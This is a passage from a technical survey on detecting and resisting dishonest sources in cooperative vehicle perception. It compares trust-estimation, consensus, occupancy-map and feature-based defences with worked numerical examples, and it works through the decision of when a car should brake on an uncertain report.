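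Waiting longer doesn't help. After 100 frames the pooled trust is still 0.95, while the separate count for the false vehicle gives 0.01. Liu and colleagues call this dilution, and prove that as true reports about unrelated objects are added, pooled trust moves towards the level those reports alone would give.

The pooled count doesn't record which objects the errors concern. An honest vehicle whose detector randomly makes one mistake in twenty would also have 190 agreements and 10 disagreements, but its mistakes would be spread over many objects, while the attacker's all concern the same one. Any penalty heavy enough to make the system distrust the attacker based on its pooled record would make it distrust the honest vehicle too.

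Liu and colleagues confirmed this by increasing MATE's penalty for contradictions. At the normal penalty, MATE flagged 11% of attackers that invented one object and 10% of honest vehicles in the same scenes. Doubling the penalty raised these figures to 23% and 19%, and quadrupling it raised them to 36% and 32%. At every setting, MATE flagged honest vehicles almost as often as attackers.

### A separate record for each source and object

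Liu and colleagues' own method, SABER (Selective Agent–object Bayesian Estimation of Reliability), dates from October 2026. It runs MATE unchanged as the first stage and adds a second stage that keeps a separate record for each suspicious source–object pair.

Opening such a record for every object would give an honest source many chances to look untrustworthy, so SABER first looks for persistent errors. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, most of a working detector's errors involved objects more than 50 m away and lasted only a few frames. An attack usually has to last longer. Liu and colleagues cite a tracker that runs at 30 frames a second and deletes an established object only after 60 consecutive missed detections. SABER therefore considers only objects near at least one source and screens them with a cumulative sum.

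The sum for each source and object starts at zero. It goes up when the source misses an object it should have seen, or reports one that nobody else's reports support, and goes down otherwise, but never below zero. If p₀ is the normal frequency of such errors and p₁ is a higher frequency that the system should detect, the steps are

up by log(p₁/p₀) after an error, down by log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)) otherwise

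With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.5, for example, an error adds 2.3 to the sum and a correct report subtracts 0.64. Four correct reports are enough to cancel a single error. Four errors in a row bring the sum to 9.2, so a limit of 9 would trigger at the fourth. SABER sets the limit using data without attacks, so that only a chosen small share of honest records reach it. Reaching the limit opens a separate record but does not mark the source as an attacker.

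SABER then compares the source's report with q, the probability that the object exists according to the other sources. The source's own reports do not count towards q, and SABER also leaves the source out of the earlier trust estimates that determine how much the other sources count. The report's consistency with the other sources is q if it includes the object and 1 − q if it omits the object. SABER weights this evidence in proportion to |2q − 1|, so the weight is zero when q is 0.5, because the other sources then give no indication of whether the object exists.

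This removes the loop in MATE's second step that let an unopposed stranger gain trust. If only the stranger can see the side road, q stays at 0.5 and the separate record does not change. But the first stage is still MATE, so the trust score it assigns to the stranger can still rise, and SABER can only lower that score.

The separate record is also a Beta distribution. It starts at the source's existing trust and fades back towards that value over time. It also includes the contradictions seen during screening, so trust can fall before new ones arrive. SABER then sets the source's trust to the lowest value among its first-stage trust and its separate records. In the example with 20 vehicles, the source's trust would be 0.08 instead of 0.95. A record stops counting once the source has agreed with the others about that object for long enough.

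Taking the lowest value has two drawbacks. A single unlucky record is enough to make a source with many open records lose its trust, so the screening has to keep out most honest errors. A source caught lying about three objects can also have the same trust as one caught lying about one.

### Results with shared object lists

Liu and colleagues built their 688 test cases from OPV2V, a simulated dataset of connected vehicles. Each case had ten normal frames, then ten in which an attacker hid or invented up to three objects. The percentages below are for a single object in late fusion, at the end of the attack. The false-positive rate is the share of honest vehicles flagged.

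| Attack | Method | Attackers flagged | False-positive rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% | 0.94 |
| Removal | SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% | 0.98 |
| Spoofing | MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% | 0.53 |
| Spoofing | SABER | 100% | 5.6% | 0.96 |

The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker has lower trust than a randomly chosen honest vehicle. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Liu and colleagues flagged vehicles with trust below 0.8 with MATE but below 0.1 with SABER. The ranking score doesn't depend on these thresholds, so it allows a fairer comparison.

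MATE scored 0.53 against spoofing, so no threshold would have made it useful. Liu and colleagues explain that an invented object has no history of support from honest sources, and that the attacker's own reports make it seem more likely to exist. The resulting doubt about whether the object exists weakens the penalty.

When an attacker instead removes a real vehicle that several sources have already tracked, the omission clearly contradicts those sources. MATE found 97% of these attackers, more than SABER did, but it also flagged four times as many honest vehicles. MATE's ranking score of 0.94 suggests that the threshold was part of the problem. Before any attack began, MATE was already flagging about 22% of the vehicles, compared with at most 1.5% for SABER.

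With three objects instead of one, SABER flagged 97% of removal attackers at a false-positive rate of 2.1%, while MATE flagged all of them at a false-positive rate of 16%. MATE still flagged only 15% of spoofing attackers, the same as its rate for honest vehicles.

The cases favoured any method that compares sources, because at least two honest vehicles could see each invented object's position throughout the attack, and each hidden object was within 40 m of some vehicle. In the junction example, by contrast, the attacker picks a spot that only it can see.

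### Results with shared feature maps

In intermediate fusion, SABER decodes each sender's feature map separately into a list of objects and then works as before. Liu and colleagues also compared SABER with ROBOSAC, which looks for a group of senders consistent with the receiver's own detections, and LUCIA, which measures how far the feature maps disagree.

The attackers altered the features in three ways. PGD (projected gradient descent) and DF (data fabrication) change them around the chosen object, while SOMBRA disturbs the whole map and can only hide objects. Each cell gives the share of attackers flagged, then the false-positive rate, both for attacks on one object.

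| Attack | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | MATE | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD removal | 3.8% / 3.5% | 31.1% / 27.5% | 76.8% / 26.0% | 48.7% / 1.3% |
| DF removal | 3.9% / 3.5% | 30.0% / 27.7% | 94.7% / 26.0% | 85.9% / 1.3% |
| SOMBRA removal | 4.8% / 3.7% | 90.9% / 3.3% | 97.1% / 26.7% | 85.9% / 1.6% |
| PGD spoofing | 1.6% / 1.6% | 24.8% / 28.2% | 27.1% / 21.1% | 55.6% / 1.4% |
| DF spoofing | 1.9% / 1.9% | 27.1% / 27.4% | 34.3% / 20.7% | 87.6% / 1.4% |

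In most rows, ROBOSAC and LUCIA flagged attackers about as often as honest vehicles. ROBOSAC compares whole sets of detections, so one wrong object is again diluted, this time by the others in the same frame, and rarely makes a sender inconsistent enough to reject. LUCIA was the best method against SOMBRA, with a ranking score of 0.99, because SOMBRA disturbs the whole map, which is easy to see in the features.

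SABER's weaker results against PGD partly reflect failed attacks. An attack that changes nothing in the decoded list leaves little to detect, but it still counts as a miss in the table. At the last frame, PGD had hidden its target in 64% of cases and made a false object appear in 32%, while DF had hidden its target every time and produced a false object in 81%.

### Which parts of SABER matter

Liu and colleagues removed parts of SABER one at a time in the late-fusion tests to see how much each contributed to detection. Replacing the separate records with one shared record for each source cut detection from 90% to 69% for removal attacks and from 100% to 75% for spoofing. Without the extra weight that SABER gives to selected evidence, detection fell to 11% for removal attacks and zero for spoofing, close to the earlier result when the judged source contributed to its own reference.

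Even with a shared record, SABER flagged far more spoofing attackers than MATE did, probably because the screening had already kept most unrelated reports out of that record. Dilution may therefore be a smaller part of the problem than its prominence in the paper suggests.

Liu and colleagues gave each of these versions its own threshold, chosen to catch at least 90% of attackers of both kinds. At those thresholds, every reduced version flagged more honest vehicles than the full method did. The memory of earlier contradictions made trust fall faster once the separate record was open, but did not make the record open any sooner.

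### Brief attacks and changing targets

SABER needs time to respond to an attack. The table shows how its results for one object in late fusion vary with the length of the attack. The false-positive rate is listed second.

| Length of attack | Removal | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 frames | 75.3% / 3.1% | 1.2% / 0.6% |
| 7 frames | 88.7% / 2.8% | 26.6% / 5.0% |
| 10 frames | 90.3% / 3.5% | 100% / 5.6% |
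| 20 frames | 93.2% / 6.8% | 98.4% / 7.5% |

A phantom that lasted five frames almost always escaped detection because the attacker's trust had not yet fallen below the threshold of 0.1. The ranking score was still 0.95, so attackers already had lower trust than most honest vehicles. A higher threshold would catch more of these attackers but also flag more honest vehicles. With shared feature maps, the detection delay was much shorter, and SABER flagged 83% of five-frame DF spoofing attacks.

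Attacks of one or two frames can end before the screening reaches its limit. An attacker can also switch to a different object every few frames, which spreads the contradictions over many records and keeps each record short. SABER adds up contradictions across objects only in the pooled record of its first stage, where true reports can hide false ones. Liu and colleagues do not claim to detect either kind of attack. Both would still be useful to an attacker, since a half-second phantom just ahead of a car could be enough to make it brake.

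SABER also assumes a single attacker and a trustworthy receiver. If only one honest vehicle can see the disputed spot, it and the attacker contradict each other equally. If their past records are also similar, comparing each source with a reference that excludes it gives opposite verdicts, and the receiver cannot tell from the trust scores alone which is right.

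## Resolving contradictions between sources

When two sources with similar track records contradict each other, the receiver needs other evidence to judge them against. It can use its own sensors, the remaining sources, or a shared map of free and occupied ground.

### The receiver's own sensors

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, devised ROBOSAC for vehicles that share feature maps. It looks for a group of collaborators whose combined result agrees with what the receiver detects alone:

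1. The receiver detects objects from its own data.
2. It picks a few collaborators at random, fuses their feature maps with its own and runs the detector again.
3. It pairs up the boxes in the two results and measures how well they overlap.
4. If the difference is below a threshold, it accepts the fused result. Otherwise it draws another group.
5. After a set number of failures, it falls back on its own detections.

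The number of attempts depends on the share of attackers, η, and the group size, s. If each member is honest with probability 1 − η, a group contains no attacker with probability (1 − η)^s. The chance of drawing at least one clean group in N attempts is then

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N

If one of five collaborators is an attacker, a group of three has no attacker with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. With seven attempts, the probability of finding at least one such group is above 99%.

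This formula overestimates the chance of avoiding the attacker in small groups of vehicles, because it ignores that the receiver draws each member from a limited pool. Only four of the ten possible groups of three leave out the attacker, so the true chance per attempt is 0.4. Counting the possible groups explains the success rates that Li and colleagues measured over 100 frames.

| Attackers among five | Group size | Attempts allowed | Formula | Exact count | Measured |
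|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 99% | 87% | 89% |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 99% | 86% | 86% |

A receiver would need 21 attempts to find four clean collaborators with 99% certainty. Each attempt took 27 ms on the test computer, so only seven fit into the 200 ms between frames.

The usual score in these tests is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false detections. With one attacker among the five, average precision was 39.7 without a defence, 63.5 for the receiver alone and 77.3 with ROBOSAC. Three collaborators known to be honest would have given 78.0. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) objects that ROBOSAC needs to know the share of attackers in advance, and *CP-Guard* (2024) offers a sampling method that does not. The objection is only partly fair, because Li and colleagues also give a procedure that estimates the share by starting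 with all the collaborators and testing smaller groups after each failure. But the procedure assumes that the share stays fixed, which is unlikely in moving traffic.

*Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) presents MADE, a method that tests each collaborator separately. The receiver fuses that collaborator's feature map with its own and calculates two losses. The match loss measures how much the receiver's own boxes move or lose confidence after fusion. The reconstruction loss measures how unusual the change in the features is, using an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input. The autoencoder has learned only from honest collaborators, so it rebuilds unfamiliar changes badly.

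The receiver then compares both losses with stored losses from honest collaborators. If 19 of 1,000 honest losses are at least as large as the new one, its p-value is (1 + 19)/(1 + 1,000), or about 0.02. MADE flags a collaborator if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. This rule is meant to keep the false-positive rate near 5%.

On simulated data, MADE caught 96% of medium-strength attackers, with a false-positive rate of 6.9%, and 59% of the weakest attackers. Under the medium attack, it raised average precision from 36.4 to 58.5. ROBOSAC reached 52.4, and a perfect attacker detector would have reached 59.8.

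On DAIR-V2X, a set of real recordings with one vehicle and one roadside unit, the MADE defence removed about four-fifths of the benefit of cooperation when there was no attack. Average precision was 59.4 for the vehicle alone, 65.0 with cooperation, and 60.6 with cooperation and MADE. The reconstruction test caused the drop, since the match loss alone kept the score at 64.9.

Neither method helps much where the receiver cannot see. Suppose the car detects ten vehicles, and ROBOSAC accepts a fused result if at least 70% of its objects match the car's own. If an honest group adds six hidden vehicles, only 10 of the 16 objects match (63%), and the result is rejected. If a dishonest group adds one phantom behind the building, 10 of 11 match (91%), and the result is accepted. A threshold low enough to accept the honest group's result would still let the phantom through. *From Threat to Trust*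 (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that comparing whole results detects broad damage but often misses the removal of a single object.

MADE avoids part of this problem because its match loss concerns the boxes the receiver already had. A new box in a hidden area adds little to the loss, whether the vehicle in it is real or invented. The reconstruction loss covers hidden areas, but it shows only whether the features resemble those of honest senders.

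Both methods also assume that the receiver's own data is sound. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) drops that assumption and allows for an undetected attack that has corrupted the receiver's feature map. A badly calibrated lidar would cause the same problem here as with a tight gate.

### Majorities, medians and intervals

Other observers may see a spot that the car cannot. For a yes-or-no question about that spot, the car can take a majority vote among the sources that have a view of it. For a distance, it can use the median, the middle value of the sorted reports.

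Suppose four honest sources place the crossing vehicle at 46, 47, 48 and 50 m, and a dishonest one reports 90 m. The average is 56.2 m, and the dishonest source can move it any distance by changing its report. The median is 48 m, and no false value from that source can move it outside the range from 47 to 48 m. But if three of the five sources are dishonest, they can set the median.

Zhao and colleagues tried a median rule for receivers that have no stored examples of honest behaviour. The receiver compares the detections of every pair of vehicles, then flags a collaborator if its disagreement with the receiver is far above the median disagreement. Average precision fell from 45.9 with one attacker among three collaborators to 34.9 with two and 23.9 with three.

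Voting also depends on all the voters receiving the same false report. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, point out that an attacker can send the report to only one victim, so the other vehicles have nothing to vote against. Voters can also lie, so in Asavisanu and colleagues' design, a central authority limits how often a vehicle can vote on the same target and how often it can vote against anyone. The authority bans a vehicle only after others vote against it in two separate periods. In simulated traffic in two cities, the design let through 230 times fewer bad messages on average than other approaches, but blocked 4.2 times as many good ones.

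A plain median gives a precise roadside unit no more influence than a poor sensor. Interval methods account for precision. In 1990, Keith Marzullo described a rule for sources that each report a range meant to contain the true value. If at most f of n sources are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the ranges. The receiver takes the smallest interval that covers every point meeting this condition.

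At the junction, the 95% range is 46.1–53.9 m for the car and 44.0–48.0 m for the stranger. Suppose a roadside unit reports 47 m with a variance of 1 m², so its 95% range is 45.0–49.0 m. If one of the three may be wrong, the receiver keeps the points that lie in at least two ranges, which gives 45.0–49.0 m. If the stranger instead reports 40 m, its range overlaps neither of the others, and the receiver keeps 46.1–49.0 m.

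Suppose at most f of the n sources are dishonest. Each end of the final interval lies in at least n − f of the submitted ranges. If f is less than half of n, these two groups must share at least one range. That range contains both ends, so the final interval can't be wider than it. If f is less than a third of n, the groups share more than f ranges, so at least one shared range comes from an honest source, and dishonest sources can't make the final interval wider than that range. If f is between a third and a half of n, they may be able to do so by submitting a very wide range.

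Richard Brooks and Sitharama Iyengar's 1996 method also produces a single value. It averages the midpoints of the overlapping regions, weighting each by the number of ranges that cover the region. For the junction's three sources, the midpoints are 45.6, 47.0 and 48.5 m and the weights are 2, 3 and 2, which gives 47.0 m. A liar can shift the result most by staying within a range that is already wide. If the stranger reports 51 m with a variance of 1 m², its range falls inside the car's, and the combined value rises to 49.3 m. If it reports 40 m instead, the combined value is 47.5 m.

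These guarantees require every honest source's range to contain the true value, but a 95% range misses it one time in twenty. If one of three sources is dishonest, both honest ranges must contain the true value, and at least one misses it in almost 10% of cases. A stronger guarantee requires wider ranges, which give a less precise answer.

### Why half is the limit

Suppose two sources report the crossing vehicle at 46 m and two others report it at 50 m. Either pair could be sending false reports. The receiver gets the same four reports in both cases, so it cannot calculate from those reports alone which position is correct.

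In 2014, Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi, working on secure state estimation, proved a general limit on recovering a system's state from compromised sensors. They assumed that the system follows known linear equations, that its sensors are noise-free, and that an attacker can make a fixed but unknown set of q sensors report anything. The receiver can recover the true state only if the remaining sensors still determine it whichever 2q sensors are removed. Recovery is therefore impossible once the attacker controls half the sensors, and often with fewer.

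If ten sources are near a junction but only three can see the side road, the receiver can tolerate false reports from only one of those three, even if the other seven are reliable. Collecting more frames doesn't help if the false reports describe a path that a real vehicle could drive. Small errors introduced on purpose look like ordinary sensor noise, so the receiver can at best keep the resulting error within a limit.

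The proof assumes that every sensor is equally open to attack, so the limit changes when the receiver has a trusted anchor. If the attacker cannot corrupt a particular roadside unit, and that unit measures the distance itself, the receiver can rely on its measurement even when the other three sources report false distances. An anchor helps only with what it can observe, and only if the receiver is right that it is secure.

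Prior information about two sources can make one report more likely to be right, but not certain. Suppose the car assigns a 0.9 probability of being right to one source's report and 0.6 to the other's, and exactly one of the two is right. The odds in favour of the first are (0.9 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.6), or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. An attacker could still get the higher figure by reporting accurately for a long time before sending a false report.

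### Maps of free and occupied ground

An object list records where a source detected something, but rarely which ground the source found empty. In Zhang and colleagues' Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), vehicles exchange both.

Each vehicle removes the lidar points that lie off the road or on its surface and groups the rest into objects. It marks the ground under these objects as occupied. It then divides its surroundings into narrow sectors and marks each one as free up to the nearest object. Everything else is unknown, including all ground more than 50 m away. The map is about 10 KB and includes the motion of each object, so the receiver can shift all the maps to the same instant.

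The receiver then looks for ground that one vehicle marks as occupied and another marks as free. It raises an alert and marks the disputed ground as unknown in the merged map, unless its own map covers that ground, in which case it uses its own map. Next, it compares the detector's output with the merged map. A detected vehicle on free ground suggests spoofing, and occupied ground without a detected vehicle suggests removal.

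Zhang and colleagues tested CAD on 300 simulated cases of spoofing and 300 of removal, each with three to five vehicles. In the table, "attacks" covers only the objects the attacker targeted, while "all errors" also includes the detector's ordinary mistakes. The false-positive rate applies to alerts about objects, not to honest sources.

| Attack and fusion | Attacks detected | All errors detected | All errors, own map only | False-positive rate |
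|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, early | 83.8% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 2.0% |
| Removal, early | 81.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% | 5.6% |
| Spoofing, intermediate | 83.4% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| Removal, intermediate | 83.6% | 42.5% | 28.7% | 2.2% |
| Spoofing, late | 80.8% | 84.8% | 78.1% | 2.7% |

The abstract gives a higher detection rate, 91.5%, with a 3% false-positive rate. The table has no row for removal attacks in late fusion because they worked in only 0.3% of cases. An attacker can leave a vehicle out of its own list, but the other lists still include it.

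Wang and colleagues criticise CAD for detecting only about 40% of removals. That figure comes from the "all errors" column, and Zhang and colleagues explain that most of the missed errors were ordinary detection failures beyond the range of the maps. The fourth column suggests a different weakness, because the receiver's own map accounts for most of the spoofing results and the exchanged maps add only 7 to 10 percentage points.

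The exchange matters most where the receiver cannot see. On a test track with three real vehicles, a car turning right received data showing a phantom object in its blind spot. Another vehicle could see that area, and CAD detected the phantom 15 m from the car. In a second test, CAD warned of a hidden vehicle 2.1 seconds before a possible collision. The full calculation took 92 ms, just within one lidar cycle.

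Detection depends heavily on timing. When some frames arrived 100 ms late, CAD found 35% of spoofing errors and 15% of removals without its motion correction, and 60% and 40% with it. Errors involving small objects are harder to detect because ordinary map errors can be as large as a pedestrian. For fake pedestrians, the detection rate was 78% and the false-positive rate was 14.5%.

Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can also exploit the rule for disputed ground by sending a false map with the false object, so that the receiver discards the honest map of the same spot. At the junction, the stranger would mark the phantom's position as occupied and an honest roadside unit would mark it as free. The merged map would then show the position as unknown, and the second check would no longer flag the phantom. The first check would still raise an alert, but it would not identify which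 sender was lying. Zhang and colleagues reply that a false map exposes the attacker at once if it contradicts the receiver's own map. This protects only the ground the receiver can see, which does not include the side road.

They also state that CAD needs at least one honest vehicle with a view of the attacked spot. In their simulations, honest maps covered 95.6% of the ground within 30 m of the victim. A quiet junction with one other vehicle would have much less coverage.

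### Sources that share learned features

In intermediate fusion, the receiver gets feature maps instead of object lists. It can compare the feature maps directly, or first decode each one into a list of objects and compare that list with a map or another list.

Wang and colleagues' method, LUCIA, compares the maps. Many fusion networks use attention, a calculation that decides how much weight each sender's features get at each position. LUCIA shrinks every feature map by averaging neighbouring cells, then adds up how far each map lies from all the others. It turns these totals into trust scores in two steps:

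share of sender i = e^(total of i) / sum of e^(total) over all senders

trust in sender i = 1 − share of sender i

Suppose two honest maps have totals of 2.5 each and an attacker's map has a total of 4. Their trust scores are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.31. LUCIA multiplies the attention by these scores before and after the network normalises it. If all three senders started with equal attention, the second multiplication alone would cut the attacker's weight from 33% to 15%.

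When there are only two maps, the formula always gives each a trust of 0.5, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. The scores therefore don't protect a receiver with a single collaborator.

Wang and colleagues report that LUCIA kept the targeted object visible in about 95% of attacks and needed 300 times less computation than ROBOSAC. These tests mainly used their own attack, SOMBRA, which draws the network's attention towards the attacker's features.

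LUCIA did less well in later tests. In *GLST* (2026), it achieved an average precision of 85 against one attacker who tried to look honest, compared with 37 without a defence, but its performance fell sharply when several attackers reinforced one another. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) found that the distance between feature maps does not reflect what each vehicle can physically see, and that the averaging smooths away small contradictions. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports that LUCIA and MADE each caught at most 10% of attacks that shifted features in a tiny part of the map, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

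*CP-Guard+* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish honest senders' feature maps from malicious ones, instead of measuring the distance between maps. The training objective pulls honest examples into a compact cluster and pushes malicious ones as far from it as possible. The examples come from CP-GuardBench, a dataset of attacked feature maps built for the purpose.

A classifier of this kind may do worse on attacks that its training data does not contain. Li and colleagues saw this with a related defence, training the detector itself on attacked data. Average precision was 75.6 against the attack used in training and 43.2 against a different one. ROBOSAC, which needs no examples of attacks, scored 77.9 and 74.5 against the same two attacks.

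Some methods also check whether observations are consistent over time. GCP (Guarded Collaborative Perception) compares each collaborator's current result with the receiver's, and compares motion with earlier frames in regions where the receiver's own detections are weak. It then combines the two tests statistically, as MADE does. STTrust, in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026), first compares features and their positions within one frame. It then corrects for the motion of the receiver and of the objects, and checks whether successive frames are consistent. Finally, it keeps a running trust score for each sender, which can be in a warm-up period, accepted, pending or blacklisted.

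Checks over time catch phantom objects that flicker or jump. A phantom that moves smoothly along the side road would pass, for the same reason it passes ordinary tracking. The sender's history also depends on a stable identity, so a vehicle that changes its pseudonym restarts the warm-up period.

Decoding each feature map separately, as SABER does, gives the receiver object lists that it can compare one object at a time. This avoids the averaging that hides a single phantom from LUCIA, but it takes more computation. Li and colleagues measured 17 ms for a prediction from one vehicle's data, so five would take 85 ms unless the receiver's hardware could run them in parallel. An attacker who knew about the check might also design features that are harmless when decoded alone and do damage only after fusion.

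### Two observers who disagree

Suppose the stranger reports a vehicle on the hidden side road, but a second unknown car with a clear view of the same spot reports nothing there. Nobody else can see the spot. The receiving car's own detections don't cover it, a vote would be tied at one each, and CAD would mark the ground as unknown.

Bayes' rule can still combine reports that contradict each other. With the earlier error rates and a 5% chance that each source lies, the stranger's report has a likelihood ratio of 14.4 and the second car's silence has one of 0.15. Their product is about 2.2. If a vehicle is there 1% of the time, the two reports raise the probability to 2.2%, and if one is there 10% of the time, they raise it to 20%. The reports nearly cancel, so the answer depends mostly on how busy the road usually is.

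The estimated probability that a report is correct is a poor basis for judging the sources. Vehicles are rare on a quiet road, so the car would almost always conclude that the untrusted source was wrong, and a source that correctly reported a vehicle would lose trust. The car should leave both sources' trust records unchanged until it has better evidence.

A third viewpoint is the most direct way to resolve the contradiction. If another source with the same error rates also reports the vehicle, the probability that the vehicle is there rises from 2.2% to 24%. If it reports nothing, the probability falls to 0.3%. The third source must be independent, since an attacker could submit both reports under different identities.

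Waiting can also resolve the contradiction. A vehicle 46 m from the crossing point and travelling at 15 m/s arrives in about three seconds. If the car can see the last 15 m of the side road, a real vehicle should appear after about two seconds. The car can then update both sources' records from its own observation. An attacker can delay this test by reporting that the phantom vehicle has stopped just out of sight.

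The car can also move to get a better view. Suppose the corner of the building is 5 m to the side of the car's path and 5 m short of the lane where the other vehicle would cross. If the car's lidar is D metres from that lane, it can see

5D / (D − 5) metres

along the lane. At 10 m it sees 10 m along the side road, and at 5.6 m it sees about 46 m. Moving forward by 4.4 m would therefore bring the reported spot into view, if nothing else blocks it.

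Until new evidence resolves the contradiction, the tracker can keep both hypotheses, one with the vehicle and one without, and update their probabilities as reports arrive. This preserves the warning without treating it as fact. However, the number of combinations doubles with every unresolved object, so ten such objects would give 1,024 versions of the scene. A practical tracker has to discard the least probable versions, and the one with the vehicle, which starts at a probability of 2.2%, could be among the first discarded.

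## Acting on a report that remains in doubt

After the stranger's report, the car at the junction estimates a 13% probability that a vehicle is on the hidden side road. That estimate depends only on evidence, but the decision to brake also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Braking can therefore be justified even when the report is probably wrong. A manoeuvre such as swerving into the next lane is riskier, so a report that is probably right may not be enough to justify it.

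### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that the vehicle exists, C_false the cost of braking for nothing, and C_miss the cost of driving on when a vehicle is there. If correct decisions cost nothing, braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and driving on has one of p × C_miss. Braking is cheaper when p × C_miss is the larger of the two, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

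Suppose missing a vehicle is 100 times as bad as braking needlessly. The threshold for braking is then a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. If needless braking counts as a loss of 1, then at a 13% probability that the vehicle is there, driving on has an expected loss of 13 and braking has an expected loss of 0.87. The car should brake, even though the vehicle is probably not there. The ratio of 100 is an assumption, but braking is the better choice at any ratio above about seven.

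Several weaker results from the same junction also exceed the 1% threshold. The probability is 2.2% when a second witness contradicts the stranger, and 1.4% when the car has a clear view of the spot and detects nothing in one frame. The car's starting assumption, before any message arrived, was already 1%. A car with this threshold should therefore approach a blind junction slowly even without a report.

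### What a low threshold allows a stranger to do

If the starting probability that a vehicle is present is 1%, a report keeps that probability above the braking threshold unless the chance of a lie exceeds 47%. On a quieter road, where a vehicle is present 0.1% of the time, the limit is still 7%. Almost any stranger can therefore make the car brake, and estimating trust more accurately often doesn't change the decision. At the junction, the car would brake whether the chance of a lie was 5% or 20%.

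An attacker can also send the same false report to every car that passes. Each car loses only a few seconds, but the road may become unusable. The assumed 5% chance of a lie may become too low, because a trick that reliably stops cars will attract more attackers.

Hard braking can itself cause a collision. Suppose a lorry is following closely, and hard braking has a 10% chance of causing a rear-end collision half as harmful as hitting the crossing vehicle. That adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 to the expected harm of braking, raising it from 1 to 6. This harm is the same whether or not the crossing vehicle exists, so the car should brake hard only if p × 100 exceeds 6, or p exceeds 6%. If the chance of a rear-end collision is 30%, the threshold rises to 16%, and the stranger's report no longer justifies hard braking.

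Early reports reduce this risk. A car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) needs 49 m to stop if it brakes gently at 2 m/s², and 12 m if it brakes hard at 8 m/s². A car that receives the report 60 m before the junction can therefore brake gently, but at 15 m it can only brake hard or drive on.

### Graded responses

Besides driving on or stopping, the car can ease off slightly, or slow down enough to look along the side road before it enters the junction. At 5 m/s, it can bring its lidar to within 5.6 m of the crossing lane, where the lidar sees about 46 m along the side road. If the lidar is 2 m behind the front bumper, the car still has 3.6 m to stop. It needs about 3.1 m, assuming a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 6 m/s².

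The table compares four responses. The costs are illustrative and are again measured in needless stops. The last four columns give each response's expected cost at different probabilities that the vehicle exists.

| Response | Cost if no vehicle | Cost if vehicle | 0.1% | 1% | 13% | 68% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 100 | **0.10** | 1.0 | 13 | 68 |
| Ease off | 0.1 | 20 | 0.12 | **0.30** | 2.7 | 14 |
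| Slow to 5 m/s and look | 0.3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | **0.52** | 1.5 |
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.87 | **0.32** |

Each response has the lowest expected loss over some range of probabilities. With these losses, the car should start to ease off when the probability that the report is true reaches 0.12%, slow down to look when it reaches 1.1%, and stop when it reaches 26%. At 13%, slowing down to look has a lower expected loss than stopping because it protects the car almost as well and wastes less time if the road is empty.

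Graded responses also reduce a stranger's influence. If the starting probability is 1%, one source can never raise it above 16%, so a stranger can only slow the car, not stop it. On a busier road with a starting probability of 10%, one report raises it to 61%, so a single stranger could still stop the car.

A second look is useful because it can change the decision. If the detector's errors were independent between frames, two clear frames in which the car detects nothing would lower the probability from 13% to about 0.15%, and the car could return to nearly its normal speed.

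Asking another source takes little effort, but it helps only if the answer could change what the car does. If the car could only brake or drive on, a second source would make no difference, because even silence would leave the probability at 2.2%, above the 1% threshold for braking. With four options, the car stops if the second source confirms the report, which raises the probability to 68%, and continues slowly and looks if the source is silent. This reduces the expected loss from 0.52 to about 0.34 if the second source is independent and answers in time.

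### Hybrid surveillance in aircraft

A similar decision arises on airliners, which receive the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Their Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) was designed to work without relying on those broadcasts. It sends a radio interrogation to a nearby aircraft, whose transponder replies automatically. TCAS calculates the range from the delay before the reply, measures the bearing with a directional antenna, and takes the altitude from the reply itself. If the two aircraft are on course to pass too close, TCAS alerts the crew and then gives instructions for avoiding a collision.

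Interrogations take up radio capacity. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Report on Improved Hybrid Surveillance Validation* (2015), from a European air-traffic research programme, TCAS accounted for about half of all communication on the channel that transponders use in European airspace. In crowded airspace, TCAS must shorten its range to limit interference. ADS-B broadcasts need no interrogation, but the positions in them are only the senders' claims.

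Hybrid surveillance uses both kinds of evidence. *TCAS II use of ADS-B surveillance data through hybrid surveillance* (1999) describes the basic method, to which later standards added repeated checks:

1. TCAS interrogates a newly detected aircraft and compares the measured position with the broadcast one.
2. If they agree, it tracks the aircraft from its broadcasts.
3. It repeats the comparison at intervals.
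4. When the aircraft becomes a near threat, TCAS returns to regular interrogation and bases its alerts on its own measurements.

The comparison works like the gate at the junction, but with a fixed limit. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) originally allowed a range difference of up to 200 m. Thompson (2000), in *Comparison of Active TCAS Slant Range Measurements with Interpolated Passive Position Reports*, tested this limit on 20 encounters flown in June 1999, and no difference exceeded it. Some error is unavoidable because the range calculation assumes that a transponder takes 128 microseconds to reply, and the permitted tolerance of 0.25 microseconds alone can shift the range by about 37 m. One test aircraft also sent positions that could be a second old, which at a closing speed of 200 m/s would by itself cause a 200 m difference.

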